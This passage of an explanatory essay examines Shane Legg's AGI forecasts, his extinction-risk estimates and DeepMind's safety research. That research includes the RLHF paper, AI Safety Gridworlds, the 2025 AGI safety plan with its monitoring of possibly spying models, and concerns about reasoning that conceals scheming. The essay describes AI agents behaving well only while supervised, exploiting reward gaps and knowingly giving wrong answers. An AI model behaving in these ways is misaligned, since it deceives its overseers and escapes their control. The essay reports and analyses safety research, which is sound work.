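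Evidence that strong is plausible. The curves are calculated as if the forecaster had learned nothing since 2011 except that AGI had not arrived, but Legg had also watched language models go from almost nothing to writing software. His accounts of what models lacked show some of this progress. In 2023 he told Patel that they lacked episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific thing quickly and recall it the next day. They also made things up, could not follow streaming video, and needed search and step-by-step reasoning. He saw no big obstacles to fixing any of this. In December 2025 he told Fry that models still could not keep learning new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job. They also had trouble with visual reasoning, such as judging which of two cars is larger when one is further away, or counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. The list had become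 shorter and more specific, but it still included the memory problem. Legg again expected a solution within a few years, probably requiring changes to the models' design as well as more data.

### The rise to 65%

The November forecast is much bolder, giving a 65% chance of AGI before 2028, compared with 7% on the interview curve. To justify moving from 7% to 65%, new evidence would have to be about 26 times as likely if AGI were coming before 2028 as if it were not. Starting from the blog curve, the factor is about 12.

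It is also far from what Legg had said two months earlier. As of mid-September 2026, a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 implies about a 32% chance by the end of 2027, if AGI is equally likely to arrive in any month given that it has not arrived already. By late November, Legg had doubled that chance for the end of 2027. The implied chance per month roughly tripled, and if it stayed at the new level, AGI would have about an 87% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

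He gave no measurements to support the change, such as results from the ten-faculty battery that his team had proposed in March. AI had solved many mathematics problems that autumn, but these should count for little under his test for minimal AGI. Better evidence would be a model that learned a job over several weeks, or one that investigators had probed for a month without finding a simple task it failed. Legg presumably sees models that Google has not released, so his opinion carries more weight than an outsider's. But outsiders cannot check the basis for his opinion, and he works for a company that gains when people believe AGI is near.

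### The record so far

Legg told Patel about his forecast, "Come on, I said 50% chance." He was right that neither outcome could prove him wrong. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. At his current 65%, Legg will score 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and 0.42 if it doesn't.

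Legg's early forecast of a 50% chance by 2028 was informative because most other people gave much later dates. In an expert survey from about the same time, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2028, 2050 and 2150, so these experts gave only a 10% chance by the year for which Legg gave 50%. Another survey, of 26 contributors to a volume on emerging technologies, had a median of 2085 for AI equivalent to the human brain. Progress since then has fit Legg's dates much better than theirs. Forecasts of human-level AI also tend to move later as the years pass, but Legg's central date did not.

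Some of his smaller predictions have already come due:

- **Computing power.** He expected a supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations a second by 2020. The first officially measured at that speed, Frontier in Tennessee, did so in 2022.
- **A "proto-AGI".** In December 2011 he predicted, within eight years, a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had learned versions of the separate abilities. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could caption images, play video games, chat and control a robot arm, came in 2022 and did not process sound.
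- **A substitute for the cortex.** Large generative models did emerge within the ten years he allowed. They use the transformer, a 2017 design that was not among his candidates.

Legg was right about the direction each time, but his deadlines for particular machines were two or three years too early. The same delay would move a median of 2028 to 2030 or 2031. Two cases are far too few to establish a rule, but they are the only ones here with a clear date to check, and they don't suggest that he is too cautious.

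It is harder to say whether Legg has always been forecasting the same thing, because there is no precise definition from before 2023 to compare. "Roughly human level" had no definition in 2009, and in the 2011 interview he called the term vague. The standard he described to Patel in 2023 is much the same as the one he later gave Fry, including the search for a task at which the machine fails. There is therefore little sign that he has lowered his standard since 2023, although the word "minimal" makes it sound as though he has.

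Legg has at least not claimed success for his forecast when he could have. He was sceptical of Brockman and Huang's claim that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although accepting it would have let him point to a forecast nearly 17 years old whose most likely year was off by one. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did.

### Other forecasters

Hassabis has also moved his forecast earlier. Earlier in 2026 he expected AGI in three to five years, or around 2030. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by October he expected it in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. He is forecasting something harder than Legg's minimal AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to what Legg calls full AGI. His proposed test is to train the system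 only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, Legg's gap of three to six years would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, so Hassabis is the more optimistic of the two, although his dates sound slightly more cautious. Kanchwala also reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. All three men run or help run companies that are trying to build AGI.

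Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher on existential risk, is less sure that AGI is near. He told Robert Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Ord thinks AI systems improving their own successors will probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he still considers an explosion credible. He recommends work that would be useful whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040.

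## Legg's estimates of extinction risk and DeepMind's safety work

Legg's only known numerical estimate of extinction risk comes from the 2011 interview in which he gave his 10%, 50% and 90% dates. The interviewer asked how likely human extinction was if somebody built AI badly. Legg replied that it depended on the period. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but said that extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year period, he said he didn't know the probability, and that it was maybe 5%, maybe 50%. He didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

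The remark about eventual extinction got more attention than the numbers. NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* called it an "ominous prediction", although it has no time limit and so is hardly a prediction about AI. The same article quoted his ranking of AI as the "number 1 risk for this century". Legg put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he admitted he knew little about pathogens. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* ranks the two risks in the same order, with a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century and one in thirty from engineered pandemics.

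Even a range as wide as 5% to 50% rules out the views that the risk is negligible and that extinction is more likely than not. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so even the low figure justifies a great deal of spending on prevention. But the range doesn't settle whether to build AGI. Someone willing to accept a one in ten chance of extinction for its benefits would go ahead at 5% and refuse at 50%. When Legg gave this range, he was already working to build AGI, having co-founded DeepMind the year before.

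It is also unclear whether Legg's figures assume, as the question did, that somebody had built AI badly. If they do, and there is an even chance that developers get AI right and avoid the danger, the overall risk falls to between 2.5% and 25%. The figures also cover only one year, so they would exclude a disaster that took three years to unfold. In the same interview, Legg expected the team behind a human-level system, rather than the system itself, to scale it up to something far more capable. He thought the machine would probably improve itself after that, but he did not know whether this would be very fast or impossible.

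Legg does not appear to have published another figure since. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio had dismissed forecasts like Legg's until that year, according to TIME.

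The statement contains no probability, date or policy, which helps explain how so many people could agree on it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sign it honestly. Legg's signature shows that he still took the risk of extinction seriously 12 years after the interview, but not whether his estimate had changed.

### From an ethics board to a safety council

In 2011 Legg thought the world should spend much more on reducing AI risk, but he considered culture a bigger obstacle than money. He expected the subject to stay on the fringe until people took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes. DeepMind's early hiring supports this view. Legg told Patel that the company made its first hire for AGI safety in about 2013. The recruit had already published on the subject, but would only work on it part-time because he feared that dropping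 his other research would hurt his career. Legg also said DeepMind had always had an AGI safety group, though by his account the group went about three years without hiring anyone.

Google agreed to create an AI safety and ethics review board when it bought DeepMind, NZEdge reported. Google never published the members' names, so outsiders cannot judge whether the board changed any decision.

Legg leads the AGI Safety Council. Google DeepMind said in April 2025 that the council analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. The council works with a separate internal body that reviews projects against the company's AI principles. This gives Legg a formal role in safety decisions, but recommending measures is a weaker power than blocking a release.

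### Two papers from 2017

The Legg-Hutter score assumes that somebody supplies the agent with rewards, but for many real tasks nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensors might reward behaviour that only resembles what was intended. The researchers, who came from DeepMind and OpenAI and included Legg and Amodei, had people judge an agent's behaviour instead.

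A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to assign a reward to each moment. Meanwhile, the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips for people to compare. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first clip is

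P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. If the person picks the second clip, training adjusts the predictor to narrow or reverse the gap. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

The agent never saw the true reward, which the researchers used only to check the results. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for it to nearly match ordinary training with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary training because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the clips were too short to follow. In under an hour, the researchers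 also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward.

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the predictor learned only part of the true reward. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. Feedback has to continue as the agent changes, because the agent will find behaviour that the earlier comparisons did not cover.

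*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which Legg also co-authored, tests for this kind of gap. It contains eight small worlds, each a grid of squares. Every world has a reward function, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers actually want. In one world, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a forbidden shortcut but is sometimes absent. The performance function penalizes the shortcut either way, so an agent that avoids it only under supervision earns a high reward and a poor performance score. The researchers tested two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and neither handled the eight worlds satisfactorily.

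These worlds are far too simple to show how a powerful system would behave, but they make it possible to measure a failure that people had mostly discussed in words. Researchers still use the idea, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the gridworlds with language models as the agents.

The paper on human preferences, Legg's most successful contribution to safety, had much more influence and also helped make AI commercially useful. OpenAI later used the same basic method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn its language models into ChatGPT. Christiano and colleagues had anticipated this kind of effect, writing that a way to handle hard-to-specify goals would greatly expand the impact of reinforcement learning.

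### The 2025 plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Legg co-authored, sets out Google DeepMind's technical strategy in 145 pages. It covers harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, most clearly extinction. For most technologies, Shah and colleagues favour releasing a product in stages and fixing problems as they appear. They reject that approach for severe harms because by the time anyone observes one, it is too late. They use Exceptional AGI, the 99th-percentile level from the 2023 grid, as their reference point and divide the risks by who or what causes the harm.

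| Risk | How the harm happens | Example | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the AI do harm | A hacker uses it to attack vital infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realising it | It overloads a power line that needs maintenance | No |
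| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact badly, with no single one at fault | Developers cut back on safety to keep up with competitors | No |

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe ones unlikely. They leave out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that one developer cannot create.

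To guard against misuse, developers first test whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, they train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, restrict who can use it and protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. An internal team then tries to get around these protections, using extra advantages to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in.

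The plan's first defense against misalignment is training. People cannot easily judge the work of a system more capable than they are, so Shah and colleagues want AI to help them. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Developers would also search for situations in which the model behaves badly and train it on those. The rest of the plan is meant for cases where training fails. Developers would treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting its access and logging everything it does. A monitor that takes little compute to run would pass suspicious cases to a better one. The better monitor would often be an AI too, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it might itself be misaligned and fail to flag bad behavior.

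They warned in 2025 that the easiest argument for a model's safety, that it could not cause severe harm even if it tried, might soon stop applying. The most convincing argument would come from understanding the model's workings well enough to certify its behaviour, which they say is still a long way off.

The plan's weakest point is its treatment of time. It leaves new dangers from superintelligence to future research because it assumes that AI will not make large, sudden jumps in ability for a given increase in computing power and research effort. Yet Shah and colleagues also think it plausible that AI will automate AI research and set off runaway progress, which would leave "very little calendar time" to react. They suggest that AI could then take over more of the safety work. That might be enough, but people would be relying on AI when they had the least time to check its work.

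Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current ways of aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people with terrible aims. Shah and colleagues describe methods for aligning models "to arbitrary training targets" as useful to regulators, but the same methods would also help anyone who stole the model. This is a good reason to put more weight on the plan's monitoring and security, which can help against both misalignment and misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also recommend such controls, along with better governance, which the plan describes as at least half of the problem.

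### Making a system reason about ethics

In 2023, Legg described his own proposal for alignment to Patel, as a personal view and not DeepMind's position. He thought that trying to contain a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy" and that the system should instead be ethical from the start. His model was a person who calms down and thinks before acting on a hard decision. An AI would list its options, predict what would follow from each, judge those outcomes against ethical principles, and then choose.

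To do this, it would need a good model of the world, a good understanding of people and ethics, and very reliable reasoning. Legg compared the language models of 2023 to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, fast and intuitive thinking, because they gave the first answer they produced. He thought RLHF could improve those immediate responses but was unlikely to be robust, since it corrects the model only at scattered points. He wanted AI to use System 2, slow and deliberate thinking. He saw promise in a DeepMind project led by Geoffrey Irving, in which AI systems debate possible actions or answers while people review the debate.

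Most of the procedure already appears in AIXI, the theoretical agent in Legg's thesis, which also predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the best, but ranks them by reward. Legg's proposal replaces reward with ethics, so it depends on getting the system to adopt the right ethics.

Patel asked Legg what would make a model follow the principles its developers chose, when a model that has read Mao also understands Maoist ethics. Legg answered that society should decide on the principles, and developers should then specify them and check that the system follows them at least as consistently as a group of human experts would. People would question the system at length before release and keep examining its decisions afterwards. He also argued that a system that bases every decision on its values would not take actions that undermine them, which is a fair reason to expect its values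 to last, whether they are good or bad.

Patel also asked whether rewarding apparently ethical behaviour could train a system to deceive. Legg agreed that reinforcement has dangers and said it was more robust to check the reasoning itself. That works only if the reasoning people can read is what drives the decision. By September 2026, Legg's colleagues Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan were worried about this. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, they wrote that people can watch for scheming and deception by reading a model's written reasoning. 凤凰网 reported that they found a worrying decline in transparency in GPT-6 Astra, a competitor's model, and warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to reverse it. They thought regulation could help. The concern about transparency applies equally to Google's models.

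### The charge of speeding up AI

Legg's proposal needs AI with better reasoning and a better model of the world, and he agreed with Patel that this partly means making AI more capable. The most serious objection to his career is that he called AI the greatest risk of the century and then helped build the company that made AI look achievable. Patel asked whether DeepMind, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had set out to advance safety but advanced AI's abilities far more.

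"I think we have accelerated capabilities," Legg replied, but he doubted that it was by much. He said DeepMind had created AlphaGo, which changed some people's minds, but not ImageNet, the image collection that helped draw investment into the field. He thought much of the progress would have come before long anyway, because the research community was much larger than one company and good ideas often occur to several groups at once. As for safety, he said DeepMind had published research for years and helped to make the subject respectable. He found the overall balance hard to judge.

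His forecast gives this defence some support. If growth in computing power and data largely determines when AGI arrives, as he has argued since 2009, then one laboratory can't change the date by much. But the defence leaves out the effect of DeepMind's research on competitors. OpenAI's founders started their company in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to reach AGI first. DeepMind thus helped to start the kind of race Legg had warned about in 2011, when he said an arms race might begin if large companies or governments secretly panicked about AI.

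The defence also makes it harder to explain why a slowdown would need Legg's support. If no single company matters much, a slowdown depends on whether they can all slow down together. Legg told Patel in 2023 that it was sensible to require companies to meet safety standards at each level of AI ability or else pause, but that concrete standards were hard to write. By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety among them.

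On 12 September Amodei went further and said the industry must slow down. Constantin reported that Legg told the *Financial Times* that Amodei's call to slow the release of frontier models, without pausing development, was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". According to 凤凰网, Legg also said that AI was advancing very fast and must not get ahead of safety measures, but that companies still needed to discuss how a slowdown would work. Musk and Altman backed Amodei, while President Trump called the industry's appeals for regulation a "hoax".

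That same week, Bilal Chughtai, a former DeepMind research engineer who had worked on AGI safety and alignment, took a firmer position. He wrote on X on 14 September that AI could "kill us all" and that time to prevent it might be running out. He had left the company in July, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). Chughtai thought humanity could still get through safely if companies coordinated to end what he called a "manic race" and slowed development to a pace society could handle. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reported that a second researcher, Josh Engels, had also resigned and said that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years.

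Legg and Chughtai seem to disagree less about the danger than about how urgently to act on it. In the September interview, Legg stood by his 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. If he still held his 2011 range, and it applied to minimal AGI however carefully developers built it, that would imply a 2.5% to 25% chance that minimal AGI arrives by 2028 and leads to extinction within a year. Legg has not made that calculation and may no longer believe the old range. But if he believes even the lower figure, "worth considering" is a very mild response to a proposal that would give safety researchers more time.
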